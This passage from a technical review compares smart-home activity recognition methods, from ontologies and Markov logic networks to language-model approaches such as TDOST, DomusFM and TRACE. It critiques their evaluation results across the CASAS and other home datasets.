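Web pages leave out relevant objects, though. A page about tea may mention a cup but never a mug, so a model built from it treats a mug as irrelevant. Munguia Tapia, Choudhury and Philipose, in *Building Reliable Activity Models Using Hierarchical Shrinkage and Mined Ontology*, point out that handwritten and trained models have similar gaps. They fill these gaps using an ontology of objects, estimating the probability for "mug" partly from related objects such as "cup".

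The object someone touches doesn't always show what she is doing with it. In *Common Sense Based Joint Training of Human Activity Recognizers* (2007), Wang, Pentney and colleagues also used information about the person's actions. This raised precision from 76% to 81% and recall from 85% to 90% over 12 activities. A language model can now supply similar common sense without counting web pages, but it also has difficulty telling what someone is doing when the sensors report only "kitchen".

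### Comparisons with trained models

For years, researchers mostly tested ontological recognizers for speed rather than accuracy. In *Is ontology-based activity recognition really effective?*, Riboni, Pareschi and colleagues (2011) tested their accuracy on a smart-home recording. The existing ontological techniques did worse than data-driven ones, mainly because they lacked temporal reasoning. When the team added a simple form of it, the techniques performed comparably to a method based on hidden Markov models.

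In the tea example, a resident who takes out a mug at 8 a.m., boils the kettle at 11 and opens the tea jar at 4 p.m. has filled every slot without necessarily making tea. Requiring the events to fall within, say, fifteen minutes prevents the recognizer from mistaking them for tea-making.

Riboni, Sztyler and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Recognition of Interleaved Activities of Daily Living through Ontological and Probabilistic Reasoning*, went further and combined an ontology with weighted rules. Their worked example is a home with one stove, one cutlery drawer and one freezer. According to the ontology, people use the stove for hot meals and tea, the freezer for hot and cold meals, and the drawer for all three. The program divides each sensor's evidence equally among the activities it could indicate:

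| Activity | Stove | Drawer | Freezer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot meal | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Cold meal | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Tea | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |

These numbers become weights in a *Markov logic network*, which scores each possible explanation $x$ of the day's events by the rules it satisfies:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\,n_i(x)\Big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of rule $i$, $n_i(x)$ is the number of times the explanation satisfies it, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the freezer, drawer and stove events occur close together and belong to one activity. The weights add up to 1.33 for a hot meal and 0.83 for each of the others, so the program picks the hot meal.

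With only freezer and drawer events, hot and cold meals tie at 0.83. The program can still decide, because it also derives strict rules from the ontology. A hot meal requires a cooking instrument, and the stove is the only one in the home, so every hot meal must include a stove event. Since there was no stove event, the program concludes that the meal is cold. This makes it depend heavily on the stove sensor. If that sensor's battery dies, or the resident buys a microwave that nobody adds to the description, the program starts to mistake hot meals for cold ones.

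Other rules deal with time. For example, two oven events more than two hours apart can't belong to the same meal. The program assigns each event to an activity separately, so it can handle cases where the resident interrupts her dinner to take a pill and then goes back to eating.

Riboni and colleagues tested the method on the CASAS recording in which volunteers interleaved eight tasks. The table compares its F1 scores with those of the hidden Markov model that Singla's group trained on the same recording. The middle column shows the scores for a version that uses the new rules but takes its weights from labelled data.

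| Task | Hidden Markov model | Rules, weights from labels | Rules, weights from ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling medicine dispenser | 0.656 | 0.803 | 0.848 |
| Watching a DVD | 0.862 | 0.882 | 0.811 |
| Watering plants | 0.285 | 0.740 | 0.720 |
| Answering the phone | 0.589 | 0.688 | 0.723 |
| Writing a birthday card | 0.828 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| Making soup | 0.826 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Cleaning | 0.881 | 0.781 | 0.574 |
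| Choosing an outfit | 0.673 | 0.904 | 0.882 |
| **Average** | 0.700 | 0.810 | 0.781 |

The ontology beat the trained model on five of the eight tasks and on average. Its equal weights did almost as well as weights learned from labels. Cleaning accounts for about nine-tenths of the difference between the two averages. A rough guess about each object's use seems to be enough for tasks with distinctive objects.

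The comparison favors the ontology more than it appears to, though. The hidden Markov model, from 2009, is a fairly weak baseline, and although the volunteers chose their own order and pace, they all did the same eight tasks. Under one rule, someone who gets water and soon afterwards moves to the plants is watering them. That is common sense, but it also closely matches what the volunteers had to do. The team set another rule's weight by experiment, so the method had some tuning even though it didn't learn from labelled examples.

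### The same ontology in a real flat

Riboni and colleagues also tested their ontology in the flat of an older woman with mild cognitive impairment who lived alone, using 55 days of data from 11 sensors. This is a better test of portability because the flat was very different from the laboratory and she did things in varied and sometimes unexpected ways. For cooking, the method's F1 score was 0.752, almost the same as the 0.757 of an earlier method trained on labels. For taking medicines, it scored 0.831, compared with 0.946 for the earlier method, mainly because no sensor was closely tied to that activity. It scored 0.702 on "Other", which the earlier study had left out.

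The ontology couldn't recognize eating because the only relevant sensor was a presence detector near the table, which the resident also set off during other activities. The evaluation excluded eating. If it were included with a score of zero, the average over the four classes would be 0.57.

The program also mistimed her cooking, with start times off by an average of 9 minutes and durations by an average of 21 minutes. A nurse could use it to check that she had cooked, but it would be a poor way to detect that cooking was taking her longer than it used to.

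The original method processed events in batches, for example at the end of each day. *POLARIS* (2021) describes a version that labels activities as they happen, with essentially the same accuracy.

### Habits and uncertainty

A general definition describes what most people do, and the resident may be an exception. Chen, Nugent and Okeyo accept this and treat their definitions as a starting point. Their program collects runs of actions that match no definition and compares the types of object in each pair of runs, $A$ and $B$:

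$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Making Indian tea in one mug and making English tea in another have a similarity of 1, because the types are the same. The program groups runs only when their similarity is exactly 1, and suggests a group to an expert as a new activity if it occurs at least once every two days on average. Requiring a similarity of exactly 1 is too strict for ordinary life. If the resident leaves out the sugar one morning, that run and the usual one share four of five types and score 0.8, so the program treats them as different activities.

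Habits that change because of illness are even harder to model. A resident with dementia may boil the kettle, take out a mug and forget the tea bag. The program would correctly report "making a hot drink", but her doctor would want to know about the missing tea bag. To detect it, the program also needs a model of the mistakes people make when preparing tea.

Strict logic also cannot express probability. If the tea-jar sensor misses one message, the program has no evidence of tea, however clear the other evidence is. *Human Activity Recognition and Behaviour Analysis* (Chen and Nugent, 2019) lists uncertainty and time as the weaknesses of ontologies, although the book is largely about this approach.

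Researchers have replied to this objection in several ways. *A Probabilistic Ontological Framework for the Recognition of Multilevel Human Activities* (Helaoui, Riboni and Stuckenschmidt, 2013) attaches probabilities to an ontology of nearly 150 activities and actions. *Handling Real-World Context Awareness, Uncertainty and Vagueness in Real-Time Human Activity Tracking* (Díaz-Rodríguez, León Cadahía and colleagues, 2014) uses a fuzzy ontology, in which a statement can be partly true, though its data come from a depth camera. Meditskos, Dasiopoulou and colleagues use the ontology to describe events and separate query rules to combine them into more complex activities.

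These additions work, but they make the system harder to maintain. Bouchabou and colleagues warn that new rules can break or bypass old ones. The 2016 ontology, with 235 classes and 59 properties, is also harder to check by reading than a program with three rules.

### What a motion detector can say about objects

Most public recordings don't have a sensor on every object. In the CASAS laboratory, the 2016 method discarded 45 of the 70 sensors because the ontology gave them no significant connection to any of the eight tasks. Most of the discarded sensors were motion detectors, which probably explains the poor score for cleaning, a task that consists largely of moving around. In a home such as Aruba, with only motion, door and temperature sensors, the same approach would have very little usable data.

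In *Cross-environment activity recognition using a shared semantic vocabulary*, Wemlinger and Holder (2018) considered defining activities this way for 22 public recordings but found it infeasible, because nobody had placed the sensors with an ontology in mind. They used the ontology only to describe rooms, furniture and sensors, and trained ordinary classifiers on labeled data to recognize the activities.

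Their system starts from a drawing of each home. It traces lines of sight from every motion detector to find which objects the detector covers, then estimates which object the resident is near. Suppose one active detector covers the bed and a chair, and another covers the bed and a wardrobe. If we ignore distance and sensitivity, the bed gets a score of 1 and the chair and wardrobe each get 0.5. If the bedroom had only one detector covering all three objects, they would get the same score, so the drawing can't make up for missing sensors.

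Someone has to draw each home, but this takes about 30 minutes, less time than labelling a single day of data. Someone also has to update the drawing when furniture such as a bed is moved, and Wemlinger and Holder, who couldn't visit the homes, warn that their drawings may contain errors.

A separate classifier was trained for each activity and each pair of homes, using the first 30 days of each recording. The table compares the transferred classifiers with ones trained on the target home's own labels. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

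| Recording | F1 by time, transferred | F1 by time, local | Macro F1, transferred | Macro F1, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aruba | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Milan | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Cairo | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Tulum 2009 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Wemlinger and Holder describe the macro F1 result as a 39% average improvement over local training. The absolute gain is about 3 points, and a macro F1 of 0.16 means the classifiers failed on most activities.

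Even that gain would probably disappear in a new home. For each activity, the reported score comes from whichever source classifier did best on the target recording. For a common activity, this could mean choosing among dozens of classifiers, since there are about 20 possible source recordings and four learning methods. That choice requires the target's labels, as did picking Feuz's best source flat. The comparison also leaves out "Other", which is usually one of the local classifiers' best classes.

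Across all 20,664 tests, between 63% and 78% of transfers, depending on the learning method, beat a classifier that always predicted "yes" for the activity. This shows that some knowledge carries over, but that baseline is easy to beat. With random forests, transfer succeeded in both directions in 52% of cases and in only one direction in 25%, so two homes with the same vocabulary can still differ in how useful their data are to each other.

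### Hybrids with fewer, broader inputs

Comai, Mangano and colleagues, in *A Unified Framework for Human Activity Recognition Data Preprocessing*, simplify the description of a home much further. They replace rooms with *functional areas*, such as a sleeping area that includes both the bed and the sofa used for naps. Within each area, *detector units* combine all the sensors that do the same job, so a motion detector and a door contact can both feed one "presence" unit. A recurrent network then receives the same 15 on/off inputs and the hour of the day from every home, at five-second intervals.

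Using the same 15 input units for every home solves the problem of sensor 17 being a kitchen detector in one home and a garage door sensor in another, but homes differ in how many of those units they have sensors for. One CASAS home has sensors for only 5, while one of the homes in an older MIT recording has them for 14. If the missing units are simply set to zero, they can mislead the network, as a missing stove plug can mislead naive Bayes. The labels are also broad, with cooking counted as "eat".

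When Comai and colleagues trained the network on individual datasets and tested it on others, accuracy was 0.55 and F1 was 0.33. A single network trained on all the datasets together had an accuracy of 0.73 and an F1 of 0.72. It was tested on 30% of the same combined dataset, so every home was also in the training data. If the team split the data at random, many of the five-second test intervals were also nearly identical to training intervals. Comai and colleagues present this result as progress towards a model that works across homes, but the F1 of 0.33 is a better guide to performance in an unfamiliar home. The paper doesn't compare the network with one trained without functional areas, so the benefit of the framework is unknown.

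A little data from the new home may help more than a more detailed description of its sensors. Yu, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal search mapping among sensors in heterogeneous smart homes*, argue that matching sensors between homes only by type, location and nearby furniture is too rough. They use this information to narrow the possible matches, then choose among them with a small amount of data from the new home. On CASAS recordings, this improved accuracy by 7% to 10% over existing methods.

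Comai and colleagues could measure the value of their framework with their existing data by running a leave-one-home-out test twice, once with functional areas and once with plain room names.

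## Language descriptions and pretrained models

A recognizer that relies on an ontology can identify tea-making only if someone has recorded that a mug is a container. Language models have already learned this kind of fact from text, so researchers now describe sensor events in words and use a language model to find what different homes have in common. One such method raised accuracy from 37% to 77% when a recognizer trained in the Milan home was tested in the Aruba home. In a later test on a continuous stream of events, the same method scored only 28%. The methods that do better also need more from the new home, such as labelled examples, a wristband or an account of the resident's routine.

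### From sensor names to sentences

Thukral and colleagues call their sentences TDOST, for "textual descriptions of sensor triggers". The simplest version fills in a template, so that "M007 ON" becomes "motion sensor in bedroom fired with value ON". The method works like this:

1. Someone lists the type and room of every sensor in the source home and the target home.
2. The program turns each event in a window into a sentence and writes numbers out as words, so a reading of 22 becomes "twenty-two".
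3. A pretrained sentence encoder turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. An LSTM processes the lists in order, and a final layer gives each activity a probability. Only these two parts learn from the source home's labels.
5. In the target home, the program writes sentences using that home's floor plan and runs the same encoder and classifier without any further training.

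A second version adds the time since the previous event and a more exact position, such as "in kitchen near stove". In the third, GPT-4 uses the weekday, the part of the day and the sensor's details to write three different sentences about each event. The fourth adds the time since the previous event to GPT-4's sentences.

GPT-4 also adds its own interpretation, which can be wrong. In one example, a bathroom motion detector sent OFF at 7:42 on a Thursday morning. A detector sends OFF just after movement stops, so somebody had probably been in the bathroom moments earlier. GPT-4 instead wrote that the sensor had remained inactive, "suggesting that the household was still embraced by sleep". A classifier can still learn from such sentences if GPT-4 makes the same mistake for both the training home and the new home.

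### Twelve transfers

The table gives accuracy for seven of the twelve transfers among the CASAS homes, with DeepCASAS for comparison.

| Trained on → tested on | DeepCASAS | Template | Template, time gaps | GPT-4 | GPT-4, time gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan → Aruba | 37.4% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 73.6% | **77.2%** |
| Aruba → Milan | 50.5% | 67.6% | 69.1% | 73.6% | **75.8%** |
| Cairo → Aruba | 65.9% | **77.9%** | **77.9%** | 64.3% | 74.3% |
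| Kyoto7 → Milan | **62.6%** | 56.5% | 56.7% | 57.2% | 59.8% |
| Aruba → Kyoto7 | 34.6% | 42.0% | 45.8% | **51.9%** | 48.3% |
| Milan → Kyoto7 | 39.2% | 38.7% | 40.6% | **52.0%** | 51.2% |
| Cairo → Kyoto7 | **53.8%** | 47.3% | 44.6% | 44.1% | 43.9% |

Thukral and colleagues name two transfers in which DeepCASAS beat every version of TDOST, from Cairo to Kyoto7 and from Kyoto7 to Milan. DeepCASAS also beat TDOST on accuracy from Cairo to Milan, by one point, but TDOST had the higher weighted F1.

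No version of TDOST passed 52% in Kyoto7. That home has sensors on light switches, taps, a burner and household items. The other three homes have none of these, so a classifier trained in one of them was never trained on a sentence about a tap. The 52% comes from the default encoder and classifier, so other setups could exceed it. A larger classifier raised accuracy by an average of 7.5% in the ten transfers other than those between Aruba and Milan.

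On average, GPT-4's sentences raised weighted F1 by 7 points over the template. The gain may come from extra information and more training data rather than better wording. GPT-4's sentences can include the weekday and the part of the day for every event, which the template leaves out, and using three sentences per event triples the number of training examples. Adding "on Thursday, early morning" to the template would show how much of the gain comes from GPT-4 itself.

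The team turned each window into three differently worded examples and, for the within-home tests, shuffled all the examples before splitting them into training and test sets. If the shuffle didn't keep examples from the same window together, about 78% of test examples had a reworded copy of the same window in the training data. Within-home accuracy in Cairo rose from 84.6% with the template to 89.7% with GPT-4's sentences, and some of that rise may come from these copies. The cross-home tests avoid this overlap because their training and test windows come from different homes.

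But the cross-home tests did use windows cut at the true activity boundaries. *TRACE*, which uses TDOST sentences for its own first stage, reports results for TDOST on continuous 20-day blocks, scored by time. After training in Milan, TDOST scored 28.2% in Aruba, only 3 points above DeepCASAS. After training in Aruba, both methods scored about 44% in Milan. Scoring by time gives sleep far more weight, so the 28% doesn't contradict the 77%. But it suggests that describing the sensors in words helps much less when the program has to label a whole day of sensor data.

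### Asking a language model for the label

A program can also use zero-shot prompting, which works without data from a training home. It gives a language model the recent events in words, a description of the home and a list of activities, and asks which activity fits best. In the porridge example, one window mixed five cooking events with one from the medicine cabinet, and naive Bayes chose cooking because taking medicine was rare in its training data. A language model has no such counts, so it might well choose "taking medicine". Neither a language model nor a person could tell much from a window that contains only kitchen motion.

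*DomusFM* tested this approach with Gemma 27B, a language model that can run on local hardware, using windows of 30 events. Its weighted F1 was 0.56 in Milan and 0.48 in one of van Kasteren's homes. Tello and colleagues' random forest scored only 0.57 in Milan when they split the data by whole days, even though it had trained on other days from that home. The comparison is rough because the two tests may differ in their labels, but a language model with no data from a home may do about as well there as a simple classifier trained on plenty of that home's data.

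Speed is a practical problem. Gemma took about 8 seconds per window on a data-centre graphics processor. In the older couple's flat on Christmas afternoon, the detectors sent seventeen messages in sixteen seconds. A program that requested a new label from Gemma after each message would have taken more than two minutes to process them all.

Prompts can also stop working well when the model changes. *Thou Shalt Not Prompt* cites an experiment in which Takeda and colleagues gave the same prompt to successive versions of a language model, and recognition got worse with the upgrades. People usually adjust a prompt until it works with one version, and the next version may respond to the same words differently, so the decline doesn't mean that newer models know less about daily life.

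For health monitoring, even an upgrade that improves recognition could make the record misleading. If a provider replaces the model and the new version detects fewer meals, the resident will look as if they have started eating less. Running a fixed version on local hardware avoids this and also keeps private data, such as bathroom visits, inside the home.

### Matching summaries to activity descriptions

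*Thou Shalt Not Prompt* still uses general knowledge, but without a prompt. The program writes a short summary of each stretch of data, giving its start, end and duration, the two most common locations, and the two sensors that fired most. The researchers also write one sentence about each activity, saying how long it usually takes, where it happens and which sensors are typical of it. For example, the sentence for desk work in Milan mentions the desk in the room used for work and television.

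The same kind of sentence encoder that TDOST uses turns the summary $s$ and each description $d_a$ into lists of numbers, $E(s)$ and $E(d_a)$. The program then picks the activity whose description is most similar to the summary:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \frac{E(s)\cdot E(d_a)}{\lVert E(s)\rVert\,\lVert E(d_a)\rVert}$$

Nothing in this procedure learns from sensor data. The results were:

| Recording | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
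|---|---|---|
| MARBLE | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Aruba | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| ARAS | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Milan | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Kyoto7 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Cairo | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Some of the errors in Cairo are unavoidable because its labels distinguish one resident's sleeping and waking from the other's, and a summary of motion events doesn't show who moved. A system that only had to report that someone was asleep would score higher.

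In other ways the test was too easy. It left out the "Other" class, and the summaries state how long each activity lasted. A seven-hour activity in the bedroom is almost certainly sleep, but a live system classifying it at midnight can't use the duration because the activity hasn't ended yet.

The summary can also omit the most important clue. In the mixed porridge window, the fridge door and the kitchen detector each send two messages and the medicine cabinet sends one, so the cabinet isn't among the top two. The researchers had a similar problem in MARBLE, where summaries of phone calls were unlikely to mention the phone, so they added a hand-written rule that the summary must mention the phone's sensors whenever they appear. They wrote such rules from common sense, without looking at labelled examples, but someone still has to think of the right ones for each new set of sensors.

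Without the summaries, accuracy in Aruba fell from 71% to 9%. So the general knowledge in a sentence encoder helps little until someone chooses which facts about the data to put into words. If the resident provides a few labelled examples, the method can also use each example's summary as another description of that activity, which improved results in five of the six recordings.

### Pretraining on other people's homes

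*DomusFM* uses language to describe the sensors but learns about behaviour from sensor data. For each event, a small, fixed sentence encoder turns the names of the object, the room and the sensor type into numbers. A stove and an oven therefore start out close together, and a stove and a bed far apart. Other parts of the model encode the ON or OFF message and the time. They place the hour $h$ on a circle, so that 23:00 is close to 01:00:

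$$\left(\sin\frac{2\pi k h}{24},\; \cos\frac{2\pi k h}{24}\right)$$

Here $k = 1, 2, \dots$ divides the day at coarser and finer scales. An attention layer combines all this into one list of 384 numbers per event, so kitchen motion at 7 a.m. can have a different list from kitchen motion at 11 p.m. A transformer then adjusts each list according to the other 29 events in the window. The model has 36 million parameters, about 1/750 as many as Gemma 27B, and takes 10 milliseconds per window on a cheap home computer.

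Pretraining needs no activity labels. The program blanks out part of a window and trains the model to recognize the result as a version of the same window. At first it blanks out single details, such as the room of one event, and later whole events. The loss for window $i$ is

$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i'/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_i\cdot z_j'/\tau)}$$

where $z_i$ represents the original window, $z_i'$ the version with gaps, and the sum runs over all the windows in the batch. The constant $\tau$ sets how heavily the model pays for confusing similar windows. If the word "kitchen" is missing from a porridge window, the model can still match the two versions by using the fridge and the stove. In this way it learns which events tend to go together.

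The team pretrained the model on six recordings and then adapted it to a seventh using some of that home's labels. The table gives weighted F1.

| Target recording | DeepCASAS, 5% of labels | DomusFM without pretraining, 5% | DomusFM, 5% | DomusFM, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Aruba | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| van Kasteren A | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
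| van Kasteren C | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Orange4Home | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| MuRAL | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| UCI home B | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| **Average** | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

With 5% of the labels, DomusFM beats DeepCASAS by 0.20 on average. About half of that advantage remains without pretraining, so that half must come from the sensor descriptions and the network's design. The other half comes from pretraining on data from other homes. Pretraining on unrelated data doesn't seem to help. Chronos-2, which Amazon pretrained to forecast general time series, averaged 0.43 with the same labels, no better than DeepCASAS.

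DomusFM also avoids translating labels between homes. It learns each home's own list of activities from the labelled examples, so nobody has to decide whether washing dishes counts as "work". Its training and testing include the "Other" label, which makes the task more realistic.

### How the target data were split

The main weakness is that the training data very probably contains near-copies of the test windows. The team used ordinary five-fold cross-validation on heavily overlapping windows, with no step to keep windows from the same day in the same fold.

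Tello and colleagues' random forest scored 0.95 in Milan when its training data included near-copies of the test data, and 0.57 when whole days were held out. DomusFM's score of 0.92 there is much closer to the first result.

DomusFM may be especially good at matching near-copies, because it receives the weekday, hour and second of every event, and overlapping windows share the exact times of their common events. The team left out the month because most of the recordings are too short to teach the model about seasons.

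The near-copies affect the comparison with zero-shot prompting most. DomusFM scored 0.72 in Milan with 5% of the labels, against Gemma's 0.56, but Gemma had no training windows from Milan and so couldn't benefit from near-copies. DomusFM's gain from pretraining, from 0.58 to 0.72, is more believable because both versions had the same labelled examples, though the pretrained version may simply be better at using the near-copies.

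The code is public, so another group could easily repeat the test using labels from only the first ten days and holding out later weeks.

### Adding the resident's routine

TDOST and DomusFM both label short windows. *TRACE* adds a language model that can take the rest of the day into account. *TRACE* first runs a TDOST recognizer over the events. For each minute, it also writes a summary of where the resident was, which objects they used, and the temperature and humidity. If the last event came from the front door or the entrance and nothing follows for three minutes, *TRACE* records the resident as out in the summary.

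Every ten minutes, the language model receives these labels and summaries with a description of the home and of the resident's usual times, places and habits. It gives each minute a label, a second choice and a reason. In a second request, the model smooths the result, using the recent history to join fragments and check unlikely changes. If the resident wears a wristband, the first request also includes the wristband's estimates of sleep and sitting.

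The table gives accuracy by time in homes that the recognizer hadn't trained in.

| Trained on → tested on | DeepCASAS | TDOST | TRACE | TRACE, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan → Aruba | 24.9% | 28.2% | 55.8% | 47.3% |
| Aruba → Milan | 44.5% | 44.2% | 55.7% | 31.8% |
| Kyoto7 → Aruba | 12.8% | 7.1% | 49.8% | 24.5% |
| Kyoto7 → Milan | 7.9% | 6.5% | 44.4% | 22.3% |
| Aruba → Kyoto7 | 14.1% | 37.5% | 36.0% | 13.8% |
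| Milan → Kyoto7 | 37.2% | 16.5% | 38.7% | 18.7% |

TRACE has the highest accuracy in five of the six transfers, often by a wide margin, but its accuracy still depends on where the recognizer was trained. In Milan, TRACE scored 54.0% with a recognizer trained on Milan's own data and 55.7% with one trained in Aruba, but only 44.4% with one trained in Kyoto7. TDOST alone scored just 6.5% in Milan after training in Kyoto7, so much of TRACE's accuracy in that transfer seems to come from the language model and the information in the prompt.

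It therefore matters whose routine the prompt described. For the public recordings, the team calculated routines from the training days. If those days came from the target home, the prompt contained facts that only labelled data could supply, such as when this resident usually eats. If they came from the source home, the prompt described someone else's habits, and 56% in Aruba would be much more impressive. A useful control would be to give the language model the routine without any sensor events, because sleep takes up so much of the day that a timetable alone could score quite well.

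In the team's own case study, two people connected with the research group each spent about a day in a studio flat with 24 ambient sensors. The routines came from questionnaires. The recognizer had trained only on the Milan dataset, and the team used no data from the flat for training or tuning. The table includes ADL-LLM, a zero-shot prompting method that used the language model GPT-5-mini.

| Method | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 |
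|---|---|---|
| ADL-LLM | 30.7% | 33.1% |
| TDOST | 34.2% | 21.1% |
| TRACE without the wristband | 51.3% | 45.1% |
| TRACE without the sensor summaries | 65.2% | 39.6% |
| TRACE without the layout and routine | 71.6% | 45.5% |
| Full TRACE | 80.2% | 58.9% |

Removing the wristband lowers weighted F1 the most, by 29 points, which is a drawback for a technology meant for people who don't reliably wear one. With ambient sensors alone, TRACE still clearly beats the other two methods. The summaries matter most for leaving home, where F1 falls from 76% to 6% without them. The layout and routine matter most for work. The flat's only table is in the dining area, and without this information the system never recognized work.

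These results are encouraging for a flat that supplied no labels, but they cover about 50 hours and two people who knew the project. TRACE also did worse than ADL-LLM on cooking, with an F1 of 36% compared with 52%.

### When a routine hides a change

Describing a resident's routine in the prompt helps the language model interpret unclear evidence, but it may also hide changes that the family wants to know about. Suppose the prompt says that the resident eats dinner at six, but she loses her appetite and starts sitting at the table with a magazine instead. The sensor events look much the same, so the model is likely to label them "eating". The record would then show regular dinners for weeks after they had stopped.

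The smoothing carries a similar risk. The language model is prompted to treat very short, isolated fragments as noise unless other evidence clearly supports them. This removes a lot of flickering between labels, but it could also remove real events that are very short and isolated, such as taking a pill.

The team acknowledges that TRACE can't tell a lasting change of routine from a temporary one or from recognition errors. They suggest updating the routine with

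$$R_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)R_t + \alpha\hat R_t$$

where $R_t$ is the current routine, $\hat R_t$ is the one calculated from recent labels, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of change. They haven't tested this. The recent labels already depend on the old routine, so if TRACE keeps reporting dinners that didn't happen, the update will confirm that she eats at six. The team proposes to use only confident labels and to ask the resident or a carer about important changes. Asking seems the safer of the two, because the language model could be quite confident about the missing dinners.

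### What each method needs from a new home

| Method | Sensor descriptions | Labelled data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDOST | type and room | none | activities that the source home also has |
| Zero-shot prompting | type and room or object | none | a list of activities and a language model |
| Summary matching | location and object | none | a written description of each activity, and its start and end |
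| DomusFM | object, room and type | at least 5% in the tests | sensor readings converted to ON and OFF |
| TRACE | location and object | none in the case study | the resident's routine, and preferably a wristband |

Every method in the table needs someone to record what each sensor is and where it is. This takes much less time than labelling, but people don't always do it. *DomusFM* had to leave out one of van Kasteren's three homes because it was unclear from the recording what the sensors were attached to. A wrong description could be worse than a missing one. If an installer swaps the descriptions of the stove and wardrobe sensors, a language model will reason sensibly from the wrong description and mistake use of the wardrobe for use of the stove.

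Thukral and colleagues wrote their descriptions by hand and suggest that a model that can interpret images could produce them from a floor plan. It could also update the descriptions when someone buys a new appliance. The classifier wouldn't need retraining, which is an advantage over models that treat each sensor as a number.

The choice between these methods depends partly on how long the system will stay in the home. In the first week, prompting or TRACE can at least produce labels. After a few weeks, the resident may have labelled enough examples to adapt a small model such as DomusFM, which costs almost nothing to run and sends no data outside the home. How soon the switch becomes worthwhile is unknown, because it depends on DomusFM's score without near-copies.

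### Newer language models

The choice of language model made a very large difference in the studio flat. *TRACE* reports one run with each of four models:

| Language model | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 38.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% |

The two versions of Qwen3 are the same size, so letting the model reason before it answers added about 40 points. That is more than TDOST gained from GPT-4's sentences in any transfer. Results from older or smaller models may therefore be a poor guide to what prompting can do now. GPT-5-mini isn't a large model, so a stronger one might do better, but reasoning can't reveal whether a motionless person at a table is reading or working.

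Qwen3 can run inside the home if the owner buys a suitable graphics processor. GPT-5-mini runs on a company's servers and would cost about 55 cents a day. Each ten-minute block adds about 30 seconds of processing, which is fine for a daily report but too slow for controlling the lights.

### Simulated homes

Another way to prepare a recognizer for unfamiliar homes is to train it on many simulated ones. *TRACE* cites *AgentSense* (2026), in which Leng, Thukral and colleagues use language-model agents to generate virtual sensor data in such homes. The simulator tracks each agent's activity, so the data doesn't need to be labeled by hand.

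Simulation could also supply the variety that the public recordings lack. A researcher could put the same simulated resident in twenty floor plans, or twenty residents in turn in the same flat, to separate the effects of resident and floor plan, which are mixed together in Aruba and Milan. DomusFM had only six recordings to learn from, and it might learn much more about which differences between homes matter from hundreds of simulated ones.

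Simulated residents may behave too sensibly. A language model asked to plan an ordinary day will probably have people eat at the table and turn off the television when they leave the room. Real residents also eat on the sofa, spend ten minutes looking for their glasses and have dogs that follow them around. The designer would also have to simulate late OFF messages, dead batteries and everything else that goes under "Other". Otherwise, the recognizer would be installed in homes without having been trained on them.

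None of the results above used simulated training data, so they can't show whether it would help. The obvious test is to pretrain DomusFM separately on the six real recordings, on simulated homes and on both, then compare the three models on whole days held out from the seventh recording. If the model pretrained on simulated homes did as well as the one pretrained on real recordings, researchers could stop training on the same few real homes and keep them all for testing.
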